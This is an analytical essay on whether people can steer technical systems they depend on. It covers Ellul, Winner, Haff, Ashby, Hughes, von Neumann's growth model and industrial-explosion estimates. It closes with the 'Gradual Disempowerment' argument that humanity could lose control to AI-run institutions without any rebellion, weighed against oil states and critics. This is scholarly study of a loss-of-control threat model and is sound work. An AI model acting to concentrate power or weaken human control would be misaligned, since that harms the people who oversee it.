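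A proof that a program meets its specification is useful only if the specification is right. A programmer could prove that a billing program charges for exactly 30 days a month, and the customers would still get the wrong bill. People can specify precisely what a compiler should do, but nobody has yet managed this for a language model, which must respond sensibly to requests its makers never imagined. Proofs can cover much of the code that trains a model, the circuits of the chips it runs on and the software that restricts its access to other computers, but the people who approve the model still have to judge its behaviour from samples.

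## Can people steer a technical system on which they depend?

People can have the final say over a system's design and still be unable to reject it if they cannot manage without the system. This dependence threatens their control only if whatever keeps them from giving up the system also keeps them from steering it. Langdon Winner, Peter Haff and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul each gave reasons to think it does.

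### Ellul's self-augmenting system

Ellul (1912–1994) used the word "technique" for any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as machines. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) argued that techniques now form a single, autonomous system that augments itself.

Ellul used "self-augmentation" to mean that technology grows as if "by an internal, intrinsic force, without decisive human intervention". People do all the work, but nobody decides on the overall result. This is partly because nearly everyone looks for a better way to do their own job. An accountant wants faster software, a surgeon wants a finer instrument, and many such wishes together make technology grow. Ellul compared this to a market, which arises from many separate sales without anyone setting out to create it. Growth also leads to more growth, because new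 techniques combine older ones, as Arthur argued too, and because a hundred people working on a problem achieve more than one person working a hundred times as long. Techniques also cause problems that people solve with more techniques. A town that relies on purification plants to keep its river clean has to keep running them.

Technology is autonomous, in Ellul's sense, if nothing outside it decides its course. He thinks the state cannot decide it, because ministers rely on technicians to tell them what is possible, and the state chooses whatever increases the power that technology offers it. He says morality does not decide it either, because researchers see ethical judgements as outside their work and the public accepts whatever is technical as legitimate.

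Ellul also denies that the system has feedback, by which he means going back to the source of an error and changing it. People usually add a remedy at a later stage instead. He complains that builders had put up the same kind of cheap housing for twenty years, although it was socially and psychologically disastrous, because too many decisions and devices already depended on it. He also describes Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, as a project that people had to finish even after they saw it was a disaster.

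Concorde is a poor example of autonomous technology, because a treaty between Britain and France did much to keep it going. The British government had wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but the treaty had no exit clause and it feared that France would take it to court. Boeing's rival airliner never flew, because the US Congress refused further money for it in 1971.

The theory is also hard to test. American spending on research and development stagnated from about 1966 and then fell. Ellul does not count this against self-augmentation, because researchers moved to new fields such as pollution control, which he treats as part of the process. If both growth and cuts in spending confirm the theory, budgets cannot test it. Elwell (2026), in a chapter also called *The Technological System*, adds that Ellul tends to downplay how much governments and businesses stimulate innovation. For example,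 the Allied armies' need for artillery calculations in the Second World War drove the early development of the computer.

Ellul's claim about feedback is easier to check. He says that the technical system lacks feedback and that only people can supply it, by bringing in evidence from outside the system. He also says that their doing so is incompatible with technology's autonomy. If regulators have sometimes supplied such feedback, technology is less autonomous than he thought.

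### Ends fitted to the means

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they already have. This reverses the usual view of a tool as something people choose after deciding what they want. Large systems are expensive, rely on one another and need years of planning. Frequent changes in what the public wants would disrupt them, so the people who run them have a reason to influence what the public wants.

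One of Winner's cases is NASA after it had landed astronauts on the Moon. On the ordinary view of tools, the country would have retired the agency or given it a new task once it had met its original goal. Instead, NASA proposed its own new tasks, including a space shuttle, missions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. Winner says the underlying argument for every proposal was that the country should not break up such a great organisation of people and equipment. Ellul noticed the same thing in a plan for American spaceflight after the Moon landings, in which everything was reconsidered except whether to continue. Winner suggests as a general rule that if people think a system is important, and it needs a new purpose to survive, they will support that purpose whatever its value.

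NASA's later history only partly supports his view. The agency continued after its first goal and got its shuttle, which first flew in 1981. But Congress controlled its budget, which fell from over 4% of federal spending in 1966 to about 1% in 1975, and the agency sent no astronauts to Mars.

Winner claims that reverse adaptation will matter more as large systems spread, but not that it is universal. He also describes firms that dominate the agencies that regulate them, and firms that create the demand they serve. He says American power companies in the 1970s spent millions advertising luxury electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

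People are behind all of these cases. Aerospace firms wanted contracts, and cities such as Seattle and Houston wanted the firms to stay. Voters lost directing control to managers and contractors, not to the rockets themselves. Replacing the managers might not help much, because their successors would inherit the same staff and equipment, and the same reasons to find work for them.

### Haff's six rules

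Haff treats the technosphere, the world's linked technical systems together with their people and institutions, as a physical system comparable to the atmosphere. His argument relies on scale rather than motives. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) summarizes the technosphere's "quasi-autonomous dynamics" in six rules.

| Rule | What it states | The reasoning, with an example |
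|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility | Large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of the people in it | Things of very different sizes cannot act on each other precisely. A national grid affects a household through something smaller, such as a meter |
| Impotence | Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems | A large system limits what its parts can do and barely responds to any one of them. A road network stays the same when one driver sells a car |
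| Control | A person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than the person has | The system can do things for which the person has no response |
| Reciprocity | A person can interact directly only with systems of a similar size | Each side has to be able to respond to the other, as a clerk and a customer can |
| Performance | Most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running | Without that work, the system would run short of energy and materials |
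| Provision | The technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and function | People who are starving or ill cannot do the work |

*Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere*, an essay on Haff's paper, traces the first four rules to differences of scale and to the limits that any lasting system must place on its parts. Under the last two, people depend on the technosphere and it depends on their work.

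Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, puts the last two more strongly. He says that every system has the purpose of surviving, though it need not be conscious. Its parts support that purpose, and the system enables or compels them to do so, or rewards them for it. Someone who drives to work, for instance, earns the money for petrol and so helps to pay for the oil industry that supplies it. Haff may be describing mere persistence as purpose, as Kelly may be when he claims that technology has an agenda.

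The conclusion that people lack control goes further than the rules do. The rule of impotence covers only "most" people, so an energy minister or the head of a large company could be an exception. The essay also quotes Haff as saying that people can influence the technosphere, although it will tend to resist attempts to compromise its function.

Haff (2018), in *3.3 Regulative and constitutive rules*, also says that rules of this kind apply to all systems, from mobile phones to governments. If so, a medieval peasant was in much the same position, because he could not change the feudal order and had to work for it. The rules would then describe life in any large society, so they are not evidence that modern technology took away control that people once had.

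### What a controller has to match

The rule of control is the most precise of the six. Haff supports it by citing W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Haff reasons that because the technosphere has kept going for years without people understanding how, it probably behaves in more ways than its would-be controllers know about or can regulate.

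Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns a regulator that tries to keep some outcome steady against disturbances. Variety means the number of different possibilities. If, under any one response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose that the weather would leave an unheated room at one of six temperatures, and that a heater can add 0, 2 or 4 degrees. The best it can do is to hold the room to two temperatures:

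| Temperature without heating | 10° | 12° | 14° | 16° | 18° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat added | 4° | 2° | 0° | 4° | 2° | 0° |
| Result | 14° | 14° | 14° | 20° | 20° | 20° |

Six kinds of weather divided by three heater settings gives two room temperatures. A heater with six settings, which add from 0 to 10 degrees, could keep the room at 20 degrees in all six. An occupant who is happy with either 18 or 20 degrees needs only three settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 degrees.

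The air molecules in a room can be arranged in countless ways, but a heater does not need a different response to each arrangement, because the occupant cares only about the temperature. Ashby's law therefore does not support Haff's rule as he states it. A regulator needs enough responses to counter the disturbances that affect what it regulates, and it can ignore everything else the system does. Grid engineers keep the frequency close to 50 hertz without knowing who has put a kettle on, because only the balance between total supply and demand matters.

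The law helps to explain how control fails. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, voltage rose faster than the available controls could bring it down. European grid operators afterwards recommended better monitoring and voltage control, which give engineers more ways to respond but do not make the grid simpler.

Haff could restate his rule in terms of disturbances and keep much of his conclusion. People want the technosphere to give them work, health and a stable climate all at once, and different disturbances can upset each of these aims. Haff also says that nobody can predict behaviour that depends on future knowledge. A government cannot, for example, prepare a specific response to a substance that chemists have yet to invent. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could keep the whole technosphere on a planned course, but a weaker reason to doubt that people can stop a particular harm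 once they have found it. People can also respond together, and a ministry with inspectors, laboratories and laws can do many things that a minister alone cannot.

### CFCs and German reactors

In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017), Donges, Lucht and colleagues argue that perhaps the most serious fault in Haff's account is that it leaves out people's ability to think about their situation and act differently as a result. People who believe a prediction about society can even act in ways that make it false. Donges and colleagues also object that Haff mainly compares individuals with a worldwide system and neglects the institutions in between. Individuals influence governments and other institutions, which can direct large technologies. Donges and colleagues call this collective power macro-agency. It comes entirely from the people involved, but it works differently from a single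 person's choices because institutions follow their own rules and cannot easily change course.

They cite the worldwide ban on CFCs and Germany's exit from nuclear power as examples of policies that gave up a large technology. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and to end it in 1990. Rich countries largely did so by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Scientists outside the industry had found evidence of harm, and governments used it to change what the industry made, which is the kind of feedback that Ellul thought an autonomous technology could not accept.

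In 2010 Germany got over a fifth of its electricity from 17 nuclear reactors. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the government shut eight of them and set a deadline of 2022 for closing the rest. It postponed the last closures by a few months during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the final three reactors closed in April 2023.

A defender of Haff can reply that neither case required people to give up much. Chemical companies developed other gases, so people kept their refrigerators. Germany kept its grid and turned to other sources of power, including wind, sun and coal. Its exit also didn't stop nuclear power elsewhere, since China went on building reactors. Ellul might add that replacing CFCs created a new problem, because some of the main substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to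 cut those too.

This reply is right about the power to withdraw, because people replaced one part of the technosphere and kept the rest. But accepting it means accepting that people had directing control, since choosing between two ways of cooling food means choosing which technology to build. Political pressure also helped to create the substitutes that made the ban affordable. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its search for alternatives in about 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again.

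Haff replied to Donges and colleagues that a detached, physical view shows which goals people can achieve. He argues that human well-being requires ever more energy, because people need new knowledge and equipment to deal with dangers such as pandemics and climate change. Yet no system can increase its energy use indefinitely. As a short-term compromise, he suggests that people support growth in energy use while directing it towards fields such as medicine or removing carbon from the air. But people who could direct energy use in this way would have a good deal of control over the technical system.

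### How systems gain momentum

Donges and colleagues accept that past investment makes change difficult. The owners of fossil-fuel plants and equipment want to recover their investment, and much of society wants to keep using what they built. The American historian Thomas Hughes (1923–2014) called this kind of resistance technological momentum. He offered it as a middle position between the views that society shapes technology and that technology shapes society. Society has most influence over a system while it is young. As the system grows, it acquires specialised equipment, trained staff, investors and organisations with a stake in its survival, and it increasingly shapes the society around it.

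Electricity supply, which Hughes studied in several countries, went through both stages. Local politics shaped the technology in early twentieth-century London, where dozens of small suppliers used ten different frequencies, partly because local authorities guarded their independence. Today a manufacturer selling washing machines in Britain has to design them for the grid's standard frequency.

Momentum can also outlast a system's purpose, as one of Hughes's American examples shows. During the First World War, the US government began a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama to power the manufacture of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready, and politicians argued for years about what to do with it. In 1933 it became part of a new public power system for the Tennessee Valley. But Hughes thought momentum could be overcome, because a large system, like a heavy object, can change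 direction if enough force acts on it.

AI companies are building up momentum quickly. Fortune reports, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), that the company's securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic has promised to pay for a much larger business than it now has. Suppliers that build data centres or order chips because of those commitments will also lose money if demand falls short. Anthropic and its suppliers therefore have reason to look for more uses for AI, much as NASA did for rockets.

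AI is young compared with the electricity grid, but Hughes's account depends on how much people have invested in a system, and age is only a rough guide to that. The commitments are still agreements between people, who can renegotiate them or break them and accept the consequences. They limit Anthropic and its suppliers much more than they limit a government. A government could still restrict what the company sells, though more investors and workers would oppose this than would have a few years earlier.

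Driverless taxis have much less momentum. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though it said no collisions or injuries had resulted. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

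The state withdrew a permission, and the company stopped. This was easy partly because few people relied on the freeway service, and those who did could take a slower route or another car. The state could just as easily write an order barring all cars and lorries from freeways, but it would then struggle to keep its shops supplied.

### When nobody can afford to stop first

Momentum makes it hard for one organisation to change course. Competition can trap a whole group, even if each member could change course easily. Suppose that two companies are developing a risky product, and each can either pause or continue. In this table, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first:

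| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. So A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. Both continue and get 2 each, although a joint pause would give them 3 each. Each company has full control over its own decision, but neither can bring about a joint pause alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

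Butler's Erewhonian described a similar pressure when he said that people who keep old machines fall behind. Ellul says competition forces managers to adopt new techniques. In *Autonomous Technology* the competitors are states, and military planners on two continents justify new weapons by pointing to each other's. The trap can arise even if machines have no aims and people do not depend on them. It is older than industry, since medieval rulers could ruin themselves by raising armies against each other. Technology makes it worse when a small lead brings a large advantage.

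A rule that binds every company can make pausing the better choice for each. Suppose an authority imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that continues. If the other company pauses, continuing now brings 2, less than the 3 from pausing. If the other company continues, continuing brings 0, less than the 1 from pausing. Both companies therefore pause, and neither incurs the penalty.

The Montreal Protocol worked partly in this way. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country could not easily stay out and take over the market. The emperor who banned the ribbon loom in Germany had no similar way to put pressure on English and Dutch weavers. An authority also needs a way to detect cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese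 authorities took action.

### What dependence rules out

Dependence threatens people's power to withdraw from a technical system more than it threatens their other kinds of control. *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere* quotes an estimate by Haff that the world had perhaps 10 million people before technology and now has nearly 10 billion. On those figures, about 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems. The estimate is rough, but humanity clearly could not abandon technology as a whole without most people dying. People can still replace one technology with another, as they did with CFCs.

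How much time people have also matters. Rich countries took nine years from the signing of the Montreal Protocol to stop making nearly all CFCs, and Germany took twelve years after Fukushima to close its last reactor. If either had tried to finish in a week, food might have spoiled or the power might have gone out. In such cases dependence limits how quickly people can stop using a technology, but doesn't make stopping impossible.

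These arguments give little reason to doubt that people have operating control over a single machine. An operator can shut down a power station however much the country needs electricity. But if the country has no spare capacity, the operator will be under pressure to restart it, perhaps before anyone has found out what went wrong.

Reverse adaptation, momentum and competition threaten directing control, though not equally for everyone. One citizen has almost no say over the kind of power station a country builds. A government has much more, and humanity has some when governments agree. But momentum makes a technology harder to change the longer people wait. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that people can change a technology easily while it is new, when they know little about its effects, and that by the time they know the effects, change has become slow and expensive.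 California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways in 2026 with little disruption. If most commuters came to rely on the cars, the same order would cause far more disruption, though by then the state would know much more about how the cars behave.

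## What would change if machines no longer needed human workers?

People and the technical system depend on each other. Robot factories need engineers and repairers, power stations need crews, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines could do all this work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit how fast industry could grow. People would also lose any influence that comes from others needing their labour. Nobody has built an economy like this, but a model from 1932 offers a way to estimate how fast it could expand.

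### Von Neumann's expanding economy

*A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), the English version of John von Neumann's model, describes an economy that makes its goods out of one another. It examines how fast such an economy can grow if everything it makes goes back into production. Von Neumann presented the model to a seminar at Princeton well over a decade before he designed his self-copying machine.

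Suppose the only good is an all-purpose machine. Each machine makes 0.8 new machines a year, while a tenth of the stock wears out. If the owners put every new machine to work, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by this rate, so the economy doubles in about a year.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
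|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 1 year |
| Half | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 2.3 years |
| One fifth | 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06 | 12 years |
| One eighth | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | Never |

Halving reinvestment more than halves growth because the owners have to replace worn-out machines before they can add any.

With more than one good, growth also depends on having them in the right proportions. Suppose that making 10 tons of steel uses up 3 tons of steel and 4 machines, while making 10 machines uses up 1 ton of steel and 3 machines. An economy that starts the year with 50 tons of steel and 100 machines can divide them like this:

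| | Steel used up | Machines used up | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | 30 tons | 40 | 100 tons of steel |
| Machine works | 20 tons | 60 | 200 machines |
| Total | 50 tons | 100 | |

The economy ends the year with twice as much steel and twice as many machines, and can double both again the next year. An economy that started with 100 tons of steel and 100 machines would have more steel than its machines could use, so it would have to build up its stock of machines before it grew steadily.

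The general version allows any number of goods and several ways of making each. If process i runs at intensity x_i, and at an intensity of 1 it uses up a_ij of good j and makes b_ij of it, the growth factor α is the largest number for which some set of intensities satisfies

Σ_i b_ij x_i ≥ α Σ_i a_ij x_i for every good j

Production must yield at least α times as much of every good as it uses up. In the steel example, α is 2. Von Neumann proved that α has only one maximum, which depends solely on the available processes, and that the interest rate would equal the growth rate. In the one-good economy, an owner who reinvests a machine has two a year later, so anyone who takes a machine out of production today gives up two next year.

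The von Neumann model treats workers as one more input. Zalai (2004) explains in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* that the inputs to each process include what its workers and their households consume, and that the supply of labour can grow without limit. Any income beyond the necessities of life goes back into production. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model makes no distinction between producers and consumers. People in this economy eat only because their work is useful, and the model does not include households in which nobody works.

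Real economies can't expand their workforces at will, since a new worker takes about two decades to raise and train. A factory could build a robot in weeks. If robots could do every job, the model's assumption about labour would become much more realistic.

### A doubling every year

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies the model to American industry. Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that AI able to do every job people now do remotely could also control robots, and asks how fast industry could then grow without any other new technology.

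The calculation uses the official US input–output tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and related tables of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. In it, every industry keeps its 2017 production methods but replaces its workers with robots and computing. These replacements look cheap. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour does about $5,000 worth of work a week, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

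If all output went back into production, the physical output of this economy would double roughly every year. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. More factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. Robots would remove the need for those workers, so owners could reinvest far more.

Construction delays slow this growth, because machines in an unfinished factory produce nothing. In the one-good economy, if new machines take six months to come into use, the growth rate g has to satisfy

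g = 0.8e^(−g/2) − 0.1

This gives a growth rate of about 0.52 a year instead of 0.7, and a doubling time of 1.3 years instead of one. Binder finds that the American economy would still double in well under two years with delays included. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

Binder also says that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not significantly affect growth. That is too strong if factories keep their present hours. In the detailed results for that case, the doubling time rises from about 15 months at the expected costs to just over two years at ten times those costs.

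Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy resembles the one with too much steel. It produces many consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools needed to build robots. Binder estimates that if consumption stayed at its present level, electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Meanwhile, investors would bid up the price of machinery, and factories might hire more people.

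Once the economy had changed its mix of goods, new production methods could speed up its growth. Factories without people would not need offices or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again. An American steel mill of 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one but less equipment for each ton of steel, which would be an advantage if labour were almost free. With these changes, the estimated doubling time falls to between four and eight months. This estimate is less certain than the first because it mixes methods from different decades and depends on guesses about how cheaply engineers could build equipment.

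Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, had already estimated a doubling time of about a year in two other ways. The first compares the value of American manufacturers' factories and equipment in 2022, about $5.4 trillion, with their output that year, about $2.6 trillion. At that rate, the factories and equipment could produce their own value in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to about a year because robot factories could run at night and AI might manage them better.

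The second method compares the cost of a humanoid robot, about $100,000, with what it might earn. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, and pay for itself in five months. New factories would add to the cost, especially if they had to go up in weeks, so the two researchers lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to allow for cheaper mental labour.

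The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder was one of two people who suggested Forethought's first method and all the calculations assume that machines can do every job. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and at one point give the initial doubling time as "a few years".

Davidson and Hadshar also describe an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and tell them how to work better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, partly because many office workers would switch to manual jobs. This arrangement would be close to Andrew Ure's description of the factory as a vast automaton with people among its organs.

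All of these estimates describe what would happen if machines could replace every worker. They are not evidence that machines can or soon will. In August 2026, Binder did not think AI was close to that point.

### If a few jobs still need people

Economists often expect AI to have a much smaller effect, because a few jobs that machines can't do may hold back everything else. A restaurant with a thousand robot waiters and one human cook can serve only as many meals as the cook can make. Jones and Tonetti call such jobs "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They built a model in which both production and research become more automated over time, and based its values on about seventy years of American data.

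Growth in their model speeds up for at least 75 years, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Later, growth becomes explosive if machines eventually do every task, but if a small set of tasks always needs people, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at them. The two outcomes look almost the same for the first 75 years.

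Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines had taken over in the past. A model fitted to the past may also miss a sudden change in the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti disagree with Binder mostly about timing, since Binder starts from full automation and they estimate how slowly it might arrive.

Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would matter less than they seem to, because workers could move to them. If 100 workers were spread equally over 20 essential tasks and machines took over 19 of them, the 95 people who did those tasks could join the five doing the last one. Output could then grow 20-fold before there was a shortage of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, by which time Binder expects machines to have learned the last task too.

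This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly. If the last task is polishing mirrors for chipmaking machines, 95 former drivers and clerks will need a long time to learn to do it well, so the length of training matters more than the number of people available.

The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti's measure of output includes services such as health care and teaching, which could slow its growth for decades. Binder counts physical goods, and says industry can grow just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. A country's steel and robot production could therefore boom while its people waited as long as ever to see a doctor.

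### Mines, power stations and chip plants

Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so even a large rise in mining costs would have little effect on growth. Miners would have to dig poorer ores, and getting a ton of copper from ore half as rich means processing twice as much rock. Manufacturers could replace some copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful. Oil is a more serious problem, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown several times larger.

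Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them at that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. Binder estimates that an economy using solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead would take closer to two years than one to double. Energy limits growth much as machines do. If a solar power system takes 18 months to produce as much energy as was used to build it, a system that puts all its energy into building more of itself can grow at a rate of at most 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 a year. It would then take at least a year to double, even if nothing else limited it.

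Chips are harder to assess from these tables, which show how many dollars chip plants spend on lithography machines but not how few companies can make them. The detailed calculation also leaves out foreign trade, so it assumes that American industry makes everything it now imports. Until robots were able to build chipmaking equipment, a shortage of it could hold back the whole economy, even if the equipment were only a small share of the cost.

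Binder may be right that heavy spending would remove such shortages, and an automated economy might make do with older chips for many jobs. But what industries now spend on chips is a poor guide to how quickly their suppliers could expand.

### Would governments allow it, and who would buy the output?

Binder expects regulation to delay this growth but not prevent it. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state could take the business. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. A two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the output, so each government would have a strong reason not to wait.

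Governments can sometimes escape this kind of trap by agreeing on a binding rule, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. Binder says an automated economy could grow almost anywhere, but it could not start without advanced chips, which come from a small number of plants. A few governments could control the supply of chips if they agreed to. That would become harder once many countries had robots that could build chip plants.

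There may also be too few customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) points out that people are the final buyers of what an economy produces. Even the very rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they own. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as happened when Chinese developers built apartment blocks that nobody moved into.

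People would want much more than they have now. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's physical output, but that is only a little more than three doublings. After that, growth at the same pace would need new human wants, or buyers whose demand does not depend on what consumers want. For example, a government that fears its neighbour can always order more weapons, and the neighbour can do the same.

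The objection about customers is therefore strong for an economy that sells to households but weak for an arms race. Today most machinery helps to make something people will use. For the service premise to become true, an economy would have to reinvest nearly everything year after year, so that most machines made equipment for other machines and consumption might never catch up.

The Foundation for American Innovation adds that models of explosive growth are fragile, because they require output to rise at least in proportion to capital. Suppose each doubling of the machines in the one-good economy multiplies output by only 1.9, perhaps because the best sites are already in use. After ten doublings there are about a thousand times as many machines, but each makes 0.48 new ones a year instead of 0.8. Growth has fallen from 0.7 to 0.38 a year, and a doubling takes nearly two years. Diminishing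 returns of this size would eventually slow growth a great deal, but they would not prevent the early doublings that could upset the balance of power between countries.

### Would the technical system still look after people?

Under Haff's rule of provision, the technosphere must keep most people alive and functioning because it needs their work. Von Neumann makes a similar assumption in his model by counting workers' food as a cost of production. If machines did the work, neither the rule nor the model would give any reason to expect people to be fed.

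People would not necessarily starve, since others might provide for them out of duty, affection or self-interest. If the Foundation for American Innovation is right about consumers, owners would still need customers with money to spend, and Haff's rule could survive in a new form. It could not survive if owners could do well by selling only to governments and each other.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this worry into an argument that humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling. The argument goes roughly like this:

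1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's labour and thought.
2. AI becomes able to do more of this work better or more cheaply. Firms and governments adopt it because they would otherwise fall behind.
3. As they need people less, they have less reason to serve them. A company with no staff does not have to offer good wages, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies can afford to lose its citizens' goodwill.
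4. Deliberate controls weaken too. Consumer choice counts for less when people earn a small share of income, and voters find it hard to judge decisions that AI systems make on their behalf.
5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. Companies that no longer depend on people can use their wealth to shape public opinion and the laws that were supposed to restrain them.
6. In the end people may be unable to regain their influence, even if most of them want to.

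Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. If people's income tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of the economy would fall to about 3% of its previous level, and most spending would reflect priorities other than theirs. This loss would be relative, because people would still be richer than ever. It would become absolute if they could no longer afford what they need, for instance because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy, as data centres have already outbid phone makers for memory chips.

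The third step is that being needed is a large part of what protects people, and much of the argument depends on it. Some evidence on this comes from countries that depend on oil income.

### Oil states as a test

Binder argues that governments became accountable to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their people and often do, so full automation "could make every state a petrostate". *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and recommends taxing the use of AI soon, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens' needs.

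Oil states differ too much from one another to show what would happen if machines no longer needed human workers. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is. Several Gulf monarchies allow little political opposition but provide their citizens with free health care, subsidies and government jobs. Their record suggests that a state that does not need its people's taxes can deny them a say and still look after them. This supports the fear that people would lose control more than the fear that they would lose the necessities of life.

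Labour does not reliably bring influence either, because workers have leverage only if their employers would find it hard to manage without them. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that Qatar treats its migrant workers badly because it has an almost unlimited supply of them. They do much of the country's work but are easy to replace and have few political rights. Qatari citizens are better off because of their legal status, not because they do more work.

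The comparison may also understate the danger, because existing oil states still need some people's cooperation. In late 1978 striking Iranian oil workers cut production by well over half, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, which ended the old government's hope of staying in power. A ruler with automated oil fields and automated weapons would not have faced either problem.

Even so, some people remain in charge in an oil state. The ruler and his officials decide what to do with the money, and everyone else has lost influence to them. The comparison supports the view that automation could leave fewer people with directing control, but not the last step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which nobody has control.

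### Control without labour

Many people already have power over production without taking part in it. A shareholder who has never set foot in a company's factories can vote to replace its directors. Pensioners do little paid work and supply no soldiers, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, makes this point about disempowerment in general, arguing that the remedies are political and that people will keep the power to vote, choose their representatives and regulate AI.

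Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners who insist on making decisions themselves may earn less than those who leave everything to AI, so competition would push owners to hand over more decisions. They would still own their companies but might no longer understand them well enough to direct them. The state could redistribute income to people without shares, but only if it remained responsive to them after it stopped needing their work.

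People can hand over decisions and still keep control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. For example, a pension saver lets a fund manager choose the shares but can move the money elsewhere. The paper defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A company run by AI would therefore be a much smaller threat if its owners could replace the system than if they had no alternative.

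Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides into catastrophe without serious resistance. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing can organise, strike, vote for new parties or refuse to use the technology. Such movements have slowed or reversed many trends in the past, and a forecast that leaves them out is likely to make its outcome look more inevitable than it is.

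The criticism is most convincing for the years before automation is complete. Binder may be right that a robot boom would at first draw more people into factories and construction. If so, strikes by these workers would do more damage than before, and they could demand shares in the new companies or legal guarantees in return for their work. Strikes would achieve much less once machines could do every job. People who want such guarantees therefore have a reason to seek them early, even though they would know less about what automation will do.

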